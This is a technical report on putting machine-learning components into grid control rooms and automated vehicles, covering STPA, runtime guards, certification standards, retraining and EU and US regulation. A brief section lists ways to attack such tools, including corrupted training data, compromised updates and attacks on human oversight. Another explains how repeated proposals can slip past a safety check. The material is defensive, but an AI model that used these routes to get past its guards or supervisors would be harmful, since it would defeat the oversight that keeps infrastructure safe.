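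Sharing a supplier also has advantages, because a supplier with many customers sees more faults and can correct each one for everybody. But the same update system can distribute a new fault just as widely. Companies can limit the damage by installing updates in stages. Robotaxi fleets have a similar problem, since one software version may control all of a fleet's cars in a city.

### Looking for unsafe commands with STPA

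Many hazard analyses start with a broken part and work out what would happen next, a method that would have missed much of the 2006 disturbance. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with commands and identifies circumstances in which they would be dangerous, even if nothing is broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical directions for using it.

The method has four steps, which Thomas (2020) sets out in his teaching slides:

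1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and which feedback they receive.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out the scenarios that could produce them.

Each controller, human or automatic, relies on a process model, which is its current picture of the equipment it controls. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a computer that disables a spacecraft's thrusters in flight because its process model is wrong about where the craft is.

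For a grid, suppose a tool recommends opening a busbar coupler. It has calculated at 13:45 how much power a nearby line would carry after the worst single failure. The line's limit is 500 megawatts. At 13:55, a neighbouring company disconnects one of its own lines for repair, which changes the flows:

| State of the grid | Coupler closed (MW) | Coupler open (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| At 13:45 | 550 | 450 |
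| After the neighbour's change at 13:55 | 480 | 560 |

Opening the coupler was right at 13:45, but an operator who opens it at 14:00 causes the violation that the tool was meant to prevent. The control structure therefore has to include not only the tool but also the operator, the neighbouring company and the supplier that updates the tool.

| Unsafe control action | Possible scenario | Requirement that follows |
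|---|---|---|
| The tool gives no recommendation when the grid needs one | The tool has stopped during an update, and the screen still shows "no action needed" from an hour ago | The screen shows the age of the last calculation and raises an alarm when it is too old |
| The tool recommends opening the coupler when it should stay closed | The network model contains the wrong relay setting for the far end of a line | Neighbours exchange settings, and the check uses the lower limit |
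| The recommendation arrives too late | A slow cloud connection uses up the time the operator needs to switch | Operators get a deadline and a prepared plan to use if it passes |
| The operator applies the recommendation to a grid that has since changed | The neighbour disconnects a line after the calculation | The tool withdraws the recommendation after any relevant change, and conventional software repeats the check just before switching |

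Thomas (2013) also includes actions that stop too soon or last too long. For example, an operator might leave the coupler open into the evening, after the solar output that justified opening it has gone.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) produces requirements but no failure rates, so engineers still need the calculations behind safety integrity levels. Its results also depend on who takes part, and a team without anyone from the neighbouring company may never think of the 13:55 outage.

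### RAND's simulation of AI adoption

STPA can show how one recommendation might go wrong, but not what happens when dozens of companies adopt AI over several years. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this question in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. They adapted an existing model with two kinds of players: generating companies, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which supply groups of consumers and decide how much load to take on. The model does not represent control-room staff.

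The score for the whole system is

welfare = aggregators' benefits − generators' costs − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

The factor λ is large, so a mismatch greatly reduces everyone's payoff. At each step, the program picks one company at random. That company chooses a new action unless a communication fault has cut it off. The probability of choosing each action is proportional to e<sup>Tu</sup>, where u is the action's payoff to the company and T determines how strongly the company favours the best option.

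A company therefore occasionally makes a poor choice. Suppose it has two options and the worse one is worth 7 units less. If T is 1, the company picks the worse option about once in 1,100 turns, so it has a 60% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 turns. If T is 2, that 60% chance falls to below 0.1%.

Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages that AI might give its adopters, one at a time. They varied the number of adopters from 1 to 12 companies of each kind, and also tested adoption by only one kind. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

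| Advantage given to AI adopters | How the model represents it | Result as adoption spread |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | Adopters can choose any action; others can choose only actions close to their current one | More runs drifted to a worse stable outcome |
| Faster decisions | Adopters get more turns | Runs settled at a stable outcome |
| More reliable communication | Adopters are half as likely to be cut off | Runs settled at a stable outcome |
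| Better selection | Adopters have a higher T | Runs settled at a stable outcome |

With a wider choice and one or three adopters of each kind, welfare rose close to its best value of about zero, with average final scores of about −15,000 and −16,000. With six or more of each kind, welfare rose faster at first, but a growing number of runs then fell towards about −4.5 million.

A company with a wide choice could occasionally make a very large mistake. The next company to act might be the wrong kind to correct it, be unable to change its output enough, or make another mistake. Companies with a narrow choice acted as a buffer because they made smaller mistakes, which others could correct.

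When Tapia and colleagues restricted the adopters to nearby actions too, the runs settled at about −970,000, much worse than the best runs but with only about a fifth of the loss in the bad outcome. Limiting how far one decision can move the system thus improved stability but sacrificed some performance, much as a runtime guard does.

The simulation is weaker evidence about AI than its title suggests. In the original model, every company could choose any action. The "AI" companies keep this freedom, while the others have a restricted set of actions. The drift to the bad outcome also appeared when the RAND team reran the original model with no AI adopters. The cause is therefore a wide choice of actions combined with occasional large errors, whether or not AI makes them. Because the main test changed one advantage at a time, it also doesn't show whether an AI with both more options and better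 selection would avoid the problem.

Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original model's results and suggest that different starting conditions or parameter values may explain the difference. They used only one algorithm, and their model has no overloaded lines or cascading failures. They recommend both limits on AI decisions and human oversight, but the simulation directly supports only the limits, because it includes no human supervisors. RAND released the paper before any formal review to invite informal peer review.

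### More routes for an attacker

The mistakes in RAND's simulation are accidental, but an attacker could cause harmful decisions deliberately. A learned tool needs data, updates and often a connection to its supplier, and each gives an attacker another possible route:

- False measurements or corrupted training data can lead to bad recommendations.
- A compromised model update can reach every company that uses the supplier.
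- A new network connection can become a path into control systems that were previously isolated.
- An attacker can deceive or pressure the people who supervise the tool, or steal their access rights.

The last route is an attack on human oversight, which is easy to overlook because companies usually treat oversight as a protection. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that oversight must itself be secured, since a supervisor has the authority to change or stop the system. If an attacker cuts the supervisor's connection, the AI may keep running with nobody able to intervene. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate how often such attacks occur.

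CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This suits an advisory tool, because the operator can carry out its recommendations through the existing control system. A closed-loop component needs a path back to the equipment, so its guard should have its own access rights and update process. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over the component could also change the limits the guard enforces.

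Data sent out of the control network also become a target. A central store of network diagrams and operating records could help someone plan a more damaging attack. Companies can reduce this risk by sending the machine learning tool only the data it needs.

### Keeping responsibility traceable

After a bad switching decision, the vendor may blame the grid company's data, the integrator may blame a late response from the cloud provider, and everyone may blame the operator who clicked "accept". Stewart and colleagues note that it may be unclear who is liable when an AI-enabled device causes a grid event. CISA advises companies to agree in advance on roles with the AI manufacturer, equipment supplier and integrator.

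For the busbar recommendation, the agreement could name an owner for each question that investigators would ask:

| Question | Record needed | Possible owner |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool have the current state of the grid? | Time and version of the network data | Data manager at the grid company |
| Had the model changed? | Model version and update notice | Vendor's release manager |
| Did the final power-flow check run? | Inputs and result of the check | Integrator's lead engineer |
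| Did the answer arrive on time? | Times of the request and response | Cloud provider's service manager |
| Who approved the switching? | Operator's identity and time of approval | Shift supervisor |

The logs have to show whether a person or the software took each action. CISA recommends giving the AI an identity in the logs that is distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. The companies also need synchronised clocks. In the Iberian blackout, two large losses of generation occurred one second apart, so a two-second clock error could reverse their order in the records.

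Contracts determine whether investigators can obtain these records. CISA suggests contract terms requiring vendors to disclose the AI features in their products and where the models run. Vendors should also report signs that the AI can give improper advice, even if there is no security flaw. Cloud contracts should cover audits and help after an incident, and the grid company should control when AI features are switched on or off.

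Small utilities may struggle to get such terms because, as Stewart and colleagues find, these utilities often lack the bargaining power to make vendors adapt a product. Vendors can also go out of business while the equipment is still in service. A utility can prepare for this by keeping its own copies of the logs and choosing a tool that runs on the utility's computers without a constant connection to the vendor. If the utility can get neither the records nor a way to switch the tool off, it has good reason not to connect the tool to grid operations.

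## How hybrid systems are tested, approved and updated

A company can give a learned component more authority in stages, using the evidence from each stage to decide whether it moves to the next. Suppose a transmission system operator (TSO) is developing a neural network that recommends when to open or close busbar couplers at 12 substations. Engineers first test it on simulated and recorded data, then put it into shadow operation, where it runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. Operators see its recommendations only after the shadow stage.

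### From hazard analysis to closed-loop use

The criteria in this table are illustrative. The order of shadow, advisory and closed-loop use follows Stewart and colleagues' recommendation for AI on the grid.

| Stage | Evidence that opens the next stage | Finding that sends the component back |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Every dangerous recommendation on the list has a safeguard | A hazard has no safeguard |
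| Permitted conditions | Software can check each limit, such as at most two lines out of service | Operators often have to work outside the limits |
| Data | The records include enough examples of each condition | A season or a common combination of outages is missing |
| Simulation | The final check stops all of 3,000 deliberately unsafe plans | An unsafe plan passes the check |
| Replay of past events | The plans would have worked in recorded storms and faults | A plan depends on information that arrived later |
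| Shadow operation | Three months of live data produce no unsafe plan | Plans fail the check or arrive too late |
| Advisory use | Operators catch the faulty plans that trainers insert | Operators accept faulty plans |
| Limited closed-loop use | The network controls one coupler for a year without breaching the N-1 rule | An unsafe command reaches the equipment |
| Monitoring | Error rates stay within the assumptions made at approval | Errors increase or the grid changes |

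The permitted conditions serve the same purpose as a vehicle's operational design domain. Software can withdraw a recommendation when the grid moves outside them, but separate limits on each input may miss an unusual combination of inputs. For example, the training data may include days of high demand and days of high solar output but no day with both. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered edition of the international guidance document ISO/IEC TR 5469, notes that simple boundaries are unlikely to detect such gaps, particularly when there are many inputs.

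Rare conditions are also a problem for the data. If two particular lines are out of service together on 1% of days, a year of records contains about four such days. Engineers can simulate more, but then the result depends on the simulator. TR 5469 lists four properties to assess before anyone relies on one:

- **Fitness for purpose.** A simulator that uses only DC power flow cannot test whether a plan causes a voltage problem.
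- **Capability.** The tests have to reveal faults. Engineers can insert known faults and count how many the tests expose.
- **Correctness.** The code has to solve its equations properly.
- **Accuracy.** The results have to match measurements from the real grid.

When engineers test the neural network by replaying a past event, they have to give it only the data that the control room had at the time. If they replay a storm with measurements that someone corrected the next day, the network will appear to perform better than it would have during the storm. They also have to keep the replayed events out of the training data.

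Shadow operation removes both problems because the data are live and nobody knows the outcome yet. If the network makes 24 recommendations a day for 90 days and none is unsafe, the TSO can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 700 is unsafe in similar conditions. But three months cover only one season. Nobody carries out the recommendations, so the grid also never enters the states they would lead to. If operators choose a different topology at 10:00, the network's 11:00 recommendation starts from their topology, so the test misses errors that build up over several of the network's own decisions.

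In a car, shadow operation tests perception better than planning. Engineers can compare the objects the software detected with those that were on the road, but they cannot observe how other drivers would have reacted to a lane change the car never made.

After approval, engineers need an expected rate to compare monitoring results with. Suppose the TSO's approval assumed one unsafe recommendation a month, and the final check stops four in one month. If the assumption were right, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more in a given month, so engineers have good reason to suspend the machine-learning component and investigate. TR 5469 also recommends adding reported incidents to the test scenarios, so that the next version has to handle them.

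### A short safety case for the switching adviser

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the switching adviser in advisory use, the claim could be:

*Operators who use the adviser at these 12 substations, with at most two lines out of service and network data less than five minutes old, breach the N-1 rule no more often than they did without it.*

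| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser cannot operate a switch | Access tests show that it can only read data | A later software update gives it write access |
| Conventional software stops plans that breach the N-1 rule | The software stopped every unsafe test plan and repeats the check just before switching | The adviser and the check use the same out-of-date network data |
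| Operators reject plans that are unsuitable for other reasons | They caught faulty plans in simulator exercises | They have less time during a real disturbance |
| Operators can manage without the adviser | They work one shift a month without it | Nobody has reserved the redispatch capacity they would need |

The second step is the weakest. Suppose the adviser makes 2,000 recommendations a year and 20 are unsafe. The check stops 19 but approves the other, because both the adviser and the check rely on network data that omits a line outage. Retraining might halve the adviser's errors without removing this one. The TSO would gain more by comparing the switch positions in its network data with live signals from the substations and blocking recommendations when the two disagree.

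To support the claim that the adviser has made things no worse, the TSO also needs a record of how often operators breached the N-1 rule before they had the adviser.

### What the technical standards cover

Industries can base their own safety standards on IEC 61508, the source of the safety integrity levels, and companies can apply it directly where no industry standard exists. The current edition dates from 2010. IEC's catalogue entry for *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists the software part of a third edition as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition adds requirements for regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. It also sets out how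 independent the people who carry out safety assurance must be.

The 2010 edition assumes that engineers write software from a specification. TR 5469 extends the approach to AI with an example scheme that classifies each use in two ways. One is the component's role:

- At level A1, AI can make decisions within a safety function.
- At level C, it is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act.
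- At level D, it has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two.

The intermediate levels cover diagnostic uses and AI that engineers use only during development. The switching adviser belongs at level C, because a bad plan could overload a line and cause a relay to trip. The scheme requires training to end before a component goes into service, except at level D, where the component may keep learning during operation.

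TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing standards are enough for Class I, and additional methods can fill the gaps for Class II. For Class III, there was no known way to reduce the risk enough when the document was published. Parts of the same component can fall into different classes. The C++ library that runs a neural network may be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 is guidance, so a company still has to decide whether its tests are good enough to put the model in Class II.

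A planned technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, general safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. DIN, the German standards body, lists the first part, on requirements, as a project under *Artificial intelligence*. According to its abstract, this part is to be used alongside existing safety standards. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

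Vehicle makers have more specific guidance. ISO/PAS 8800 extends two other standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers situations beyond a system's capability. ISO listed ISO/PAS 8800 as being under publication in October 2024. Its final draft, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers data, testing, monitoring and retraining. It sets no detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk, because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast, so companies have to build a safety argument for each project. The hazard analysis comes from ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and an incomplete list of hazards would weaken the safety argument built on it.

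Aviation has a standard for runtime guards, ASTM F3269. The 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, treats a guard as an alternative to proving at the design stage that a complex function is safe. According to the scope reproduced by the AI Standards Hub, it includes methods for setting the safe boundaries and requires the guard's components to meet the level of assurance set by a separate safety assessment. The guarded function does not have to meet traditional aerospace standards. An earlier version covered only unmanned aircraft, according to the title quoted by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. The 2021 edition covers aircraft systems in general, and a 2026 list from the Japanese Standards Association still includes it.

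None of these documents was written for power transmission. A TSO can apply IEC 61508 to a guard that controls breakers, and can borrow the structure of ISO/PAS 8800 for its data and monitoring. But it would have to decide the grid-specific details itself, such as which combinations of outages to test and how old the network data may be. Neighbouring TSOs could reasonably reach different answers, which matters because each depends on the other's grid.

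### Certifying the component or the guard

A company can try to certify the learned component, or it can certify the guard and assume the component may do anything. Certifying the guard is usually easier because it can be small enough for engineers to read, and existing standards apply to it if it contains no machine learning. TR 5469 also favours a design that tolerates failures over one that relies only on improving the AI.

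Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that guidance for nuclear power, aviation and space now converges on an independent check of every consequential action. They say a model's confidence cannot replace this check, because the model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer in unfamiliar conditions. Their company, MSBAI, develops systems of this kind and so has an interest in the argument. They acknowledge that their sources range from a proposed regulation to research papers and do not form a single certification regime. SAE and EUROCAE are still preparing one of the cited documents, a joint standard for developing airborne AI.

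The first reason to certify the learned component is that a guard cannot check every hazard. A braking guard with its own radar can calculate whether the car can stop before an obstacle. It cannot easily determine whether a person standing at the kerb is about to step into the road, so protection against that hazard depends on the learned prediction. If engineers make the guard stricter to compensate, the car may slow down for everyone on the pavement. TR 5469 describes the extreme case, in which simple limits are so tight that the learned component merely imitates the limiter and adds no benefit.

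However, there is no accepted way to certify a large learned component. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on TR 5469, calls it an open question how engineers can verify and validate such components in safety-critical use. The most defensible approach is to certify the guard for every hazard it can check and list the remaining hazards. The company then has to test the learned component against the hazards on that list, and restrict the system's operation if the evidence is limited. For the braking guard, that might mean lowering the vehicle's maximum speed on streets with many pedestrians.

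### Whether approval survives retraining

Test results for a neural network apply only to the set of trained weights that engineers tested. Retraining the network to correct one type of error can change all of its weights, so engineers cannot limit their tests to the part that changed, as they sometimes can with conventional software. TR 5469 makes the same point about components that keep learning in service, because their behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

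The standards treat a new version of a component as a change that needs its own evidence. IEC's 2025 draft of the software part of IEC 61508 has a separate clause on modification, and ISO's draft for vehicles groups retraining with renewed validation, approval and deployment. If a company certifies the component, each new version therefore means reviewing at least part of the safety case again. That review could take longer than the interval between versions.

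Certifying the guard instead of the model could be justified if the guard's protection is independent of the model. comma.ai already applies this idea in openpilot, letting users replace the neural network but not the safety code.

### Replacing the model behind a guard

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a draft preprint, set out conditions under which a guard's guarantee holds for any model. Their "generator" is whatever proposes commands, such as a neural network or a language model. The guard calculates a set of permitted commands, and the fallback controller takes over whenever a proposal is not in the set. Four conditions have to hold:

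- Every command in the permitted set is safe in the system's true state.
- The generator has no other route to the equipment, and nothing it reports can enlarge the set.
- A proof made at the design stage shows that the permitted commands and the fallback controller together keep the system safe.
- The guard's estimate of the system's state remains valid whatever commands the generator has chosen.

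Skipping the check when the network reports high confidence would break the second condition, because a bad network could report high confidence every time. The guard may still use the network's suggestions to shorten the permitted list, since removing commands cannot make the list less safe.

Each condition can fail with some probability. Wan and colleagues prove that, over a fixed period of operation,

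probability of a safety violation ≤ Γ + Σε<sub>t</sub> + η

Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the guard's range of possible states. ε<sub>t</sub> is the probability that, at check t, the guard's calculation permits a command that is unsafe for some state in that range. η is the remaining risk in the design-stage proof. No term refers to the generator, so a company can retrain or replace it, even during operation, without changing the bound.

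The middle term grows with every check. If the calculation runs ten times a second with a one-in-a-million chance of error each time, the term reaches 3.6% in an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic calculation that guarantees each permitted command is safe throughout the range. This reduces ε to zero and leaves only the errors in the state estimate and the proof.

#### Why checking each proposal separately can fail

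Many guards do not calculate a set. They test each proposal with a method that has a known error rate, such as a trained network that estimates whether a command is safe. Suppose the test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands. If the generator proposes one unsafe command, the risk of accepting it is 5%. But modern generators often try again after a rejection, or submit many proposals and use the best one that passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability of accepting at least one of k proposals is

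1 − (1 − 0.05)<sup>k</sup>

This gives a probability of 40% for ten proposals and 92% for 50. The probability stays at 5% if the test makes the same error on every proposal, but reaches 50% with ten proposals if the errors never coincide. The 5% figure therefore limits the risk only if the company also controls how many proposals the generator may submit and how it selects them.

Retraining can thus invalidate such a guard even if the guard itself is unchanged. A new version of the switching adviser might submit 50 plans where the old one submitted ten, and the checking software would still pass its original tests.

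A power-flow check can approve unsafe plans even though it contains no randomness. ToOp's fast DC calculation, for example, sometimes approved plans that the AC check showed to be harmful. A new adviser that searches more widely is more likely to find plans that pass because of such errors. The guard needs a safety margin that covers its model's errors, so that it permits no unsafe plan, whichever adviser proposes it. Wan and colleagues assume that engineers can calculate which commands are safe, and they leave the effect of errors in that calculation to later work.

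#### What the guard cannot observe

The fourth condition is also hard to meet. Suppose a guard estimates 13 quantities, each with a range that contains the true value 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges contain their true values at the same time only 51% of the time. The guard needs a range for the whole state that holds throughout the period of operation.

Some situations also look the same to the sensors. Suppose a plan is safe if a neighbour's line is in service and unsafe if it is not, and the guard's data do not show which is true. If the guard may permit the plan in at most 1% of unsafe cases, it can permit it in at most 1% of safe cases too. Better data help only in proportion. Wan and colleagues show that

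α + β + δ ≥ 1

where α is the guard's risk of permitting something unsafe, β is the probability that it blocks a safe plan, and δ measures how well its data distinguish the two situations, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. With α at 1% and δ at 0.3, the guard still has to block the safe plan at least 69% of the time. The TSO can avoid the problem by obtaining the missing signal or by choosing a plan that is safe in both situations.

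#### How far the result applies

The theorem helps explain why Terrosi and colleagues found that retraining a driver could make a vehicle less safe. Unlike the monitor in their simulation, a guard that meets the four conditions has a limit that holds even for the worst possible driver. A company that has measured only its guard's average performance cannot claim this limit and should retest the guard with each new version of the driver.

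A poor model can still cause harm that the guarantee doesn't cover. It may propose so many forbidden commands that the car keeps braking, and if the design-stage proof covers only collisions ahead, it omits the risk of being hit from behind. The proof also assumes a single guard between the generator and the equipment. Wan and colleagues note that the calculation would have to be redone for a grid with several control rooms, which has several guards. Their paper contains theorems and a worked example but no tests on a car or a grid.

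### Regression tests, version control and rollback

A company needs to know whether a new version of a machine-learning component performs worse than the old one, even if the component runs behind a certified guard. In a regression test, engineers run both versions on the same scenarios. They need to check which scenarios each version fails, as well as how many. Suppose the old version fails 50 of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 30, including 20 that the old version handled correctly. The new version is better overall, but engineers have to examine those 20 new failures before releasing it, especially if the failures have a common cause.

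An unacceptable model can also pass a test by luck if developers make enough attempts. Suppose a developer retrains a model 20 times, and every version is unacceptable but has a 5% chance of passing the acceptance test. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The same selection effect weakens a guard that checks proposals one at a time. Engineers can limit it by recording every attempt and keeping a final set of test scenarios that developers never see.

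Version control has to cover more than the model's weights. Zheng and colleagues recommend written specifications for the interfaces between learned and conventional software, including units, coordinates and the treatment of uncertain observations. They treat these specifications as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data and its operating conditions. For example, a new perception model might measure distances from the camera when the guard is designed for distances from the front bumper. If the camera is 1.8 metres behind the bumper, the guard will overestimate the space ahead of the car by 1.8 metres, even though both programs could pass their own tests.

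Rollback means returning to an earlier version when the new one performs badly. It is useful only if problems appear before the whole fleet or control room depends on the update. Suppose a company installs a new version in ten cars that each drive ten hours a day. If needless hard braking increases from once in 1,000 hours to once in 100, the ten cars will have about seven such events in a week instead of fewer than one. The company can then stop the release. But the ten cars would take 27 years to drive a million hours, so the company would learn almost nothing about rare crashes from a trial of this size.

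The earlier version may no longer be suitable either. If the TSO has added a substation since training the old adviser, the training data will not include that substation. The company should therefore test the old version on current data in advance, and keep a conventional tool ready in case neither version is acceptable. A car should change versions only while parked, and a control room should do so when no switching is in progress and operators have a checked plan for the next few hours.

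## What regulators require in electricity and in road transport

A car maker in Europe needs an authority's approval before it sells a self-driving car, but a grid company can usually install a machine-learning tool in its control room without asking a regulator first.

### When EU law treats grid software as high-risk

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. GridOptions, which contains no machine learning, might not meet this definition.

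Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, AI software for the grid is high-risk only if it meets three conditions, which a law firm's briefing, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, sets out:

- The supplier intends it as a safety component.
- Its use concerns the management and operation of the electricity supply.
- The company using it is a "critical entity", a status that member states give to important providers of essential services.

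The same tool can therefore be high-risk at a national TSO and exempt at a small utility. A company does not have to tell its supplier that it is a critical entity. It can instead ask for a compliant product in its tender.

Most disputes are likely to concern the first condition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance, automates work or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

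A system's intended purpose is the one declared by its provider, the company that supplies it under its own name. Presenting a switching adviser purely as a way to save money would not help a vendor if a wrong recommendation could endanger people.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 (*Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026), before the new definition became law. The consultation closed on 23 July. The final version is expected by the end of 2026, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. Such guidelines do not bind courts, but judges may take them into account.

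Under the draft's narrow definition, a safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting a dangerous situation or limiting the harm. Software that supervises another safety system also counts, so a runtime guard that used machine learning could itself be high-risk. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count.

### A load forecast, a switching adviser and a voltage controller

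The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples from the draft, excludes demand forecasting from the high-risk class because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a supervised forecast of grid imbalances on the grounds that the forecast has no direct link to the harm, though it states that errors could affect grid stability. The amended Act does not mention a direct link, and its test is only whether a failure would endanger health and safety. Excluding a forecast is therefore most convincing where reserves and automatic generation control can compensate for its errors.

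A switching adviser, such as a tool that recommends opening a busbar coupler, is a borderline case because it resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples and two of its exempt ones. The high-risk example is software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution and grid stability. The exempt examples are software that detects anomalies for an operator to check and software that warns the control room of a coming outage.

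The Commission exempts the outage warning partly because the operator decides how to respond to it. But under the draft's general principles, human involvement does not affect classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

A better test is what happens when the adviser is wrong. The Commission exempts a maintenance tool for gas pipelines because the tool does not control safety functions and the existing safety systems work independently of it. By the same reasoning, an adviser would probably be exempt if its plans had to pass a conventional N-1 check, but probably not if it operated the switches itself. The argument fails if the adviser and the check use the same out-of-date network data.

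An automatic voltage controller would connect and disconnect shunt reactors without waiting for an operator. Its purpose is to keep the voltage within limits that protect equipment, and its failure could set off disconnections like those that blacked out Spain and Portugal. It appears to meet the definition through both its purpose and the consequences of its failure.

### Can a controller be too necessary to count?

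Recital 55, part of the AI Act's introductory explanation, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". A grid cannot run without voltage control, so a supplier could argue that its controller is operating equipment rather than a safety component.

The Commission's examples give the argument some support. It classes software that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges as a safety component, and adds that the software, like an emergency button, is not needed to manage the bridge. But it exempts a traffic-analysis platform partly because traffic systems can function without it, and it classes a translation tool for public transport staff as high-risk while calling it necessary. The Commission therefore treats being dispensable as a reason for high-risk status in one example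 and for exemption in another.

The objection is weaker against the Act itself, because a recital cannot override an article, and the amended Article 6 covers any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, necessary or not.

The objection would also produce a perverse result. If a TSO keeps a conventional controller ready to take over, the grid can function without the learned one, so the learned one would be high-risk. Scrapping the conventional controller would make the learned one necessary and exempt it from the high-risk duties, even though it would then be more dangerous. A supplier would be unwise to rely on this reading. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by adding a closed-loop voltage controller to its final examples.

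### Duties from December 2027

The duties for high-risk grid software apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, document the design, keep logs, and show that the system is accurate and secure. The provider can assess most grid software without an outside body. A TSO that builds its own tool is both provider and user.

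Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisors must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

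Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action of a grid controller, so closed-loop use remains legal. The duty to allow a safe stop is easy to meet for a switching adviser, because the operator can shut it down and use conventional tools. If a voltage controller stops, the reactors stay as they are, which is safe only until the voltage changes. A voltage controller therefore needs a fallback controller to meet this duty in practice.

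The company using the system must assign trained people who have the authority to intervene. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Lawyers could dispute whether a blackout is irreversible if operators restore power overnight.

Systems already in service before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to install tools early and postpone redesigning them, which could leave known weaknesses in place.

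Companies also have to prepare without most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. The October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the 2027 date will not move even if the standards are late.

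The Act does not settle who pays for damage. EU rules on defective products now cover software, but the Florence School of Regulation points out that they do not cover damage to the electricity network from an AI malfunction. A TSO would have to claim under national law, which differs between countries, so neighbouring TSOs affected by the same fault could have different chances of compensation.

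### Reports and general reliability rules in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for grid software. NERC's reliability standards are binding, but they regulate how the grid is operated, not what type of software is used. For example, transmission operators must assess the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes and employ certified control-room staff. A company is still responsible if it breaches a standard by following bad software advice.

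NERC's white paper on machine learning in real-time operations creates no new duties. The CISA-led guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary.

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report twice a year on the AI they use, with the first reports due within 60 days. The order covers gas, water and electricity, according to Walton (2026) in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the growing uses of AI. An official described possible failures and misconfigurations as a new category of risk.

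The utilities do not need approval for a new tool. The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs. An inventory would help establish how many utilities have moved AI from office work into grid operations.

Connecticut is at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's utility regulator for an inquiry into utilities' use of AI. They want details of each AI system, including the level of human oversight and any outside vendors, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. The request also covers metering and maintenance technology in power plants. Tong says utilities are certainly using AI, but the public cannot find out how much.

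### Approval of automated vehicles in Europe

The EU's AI Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law. Its high-risk duties do not apply directly to driving software, even if that software is a safety component. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under the EU's vehicle regulations. The Act does apply to traffic management, and the Commission's draft classes AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk.

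Under type approval, a national authority examines a vehicle design before the maker can sell it, and the approval is valid throughout the EU. Many of the technical requirements come from WP.29, a United Nations forum. Its Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without constant supervision.

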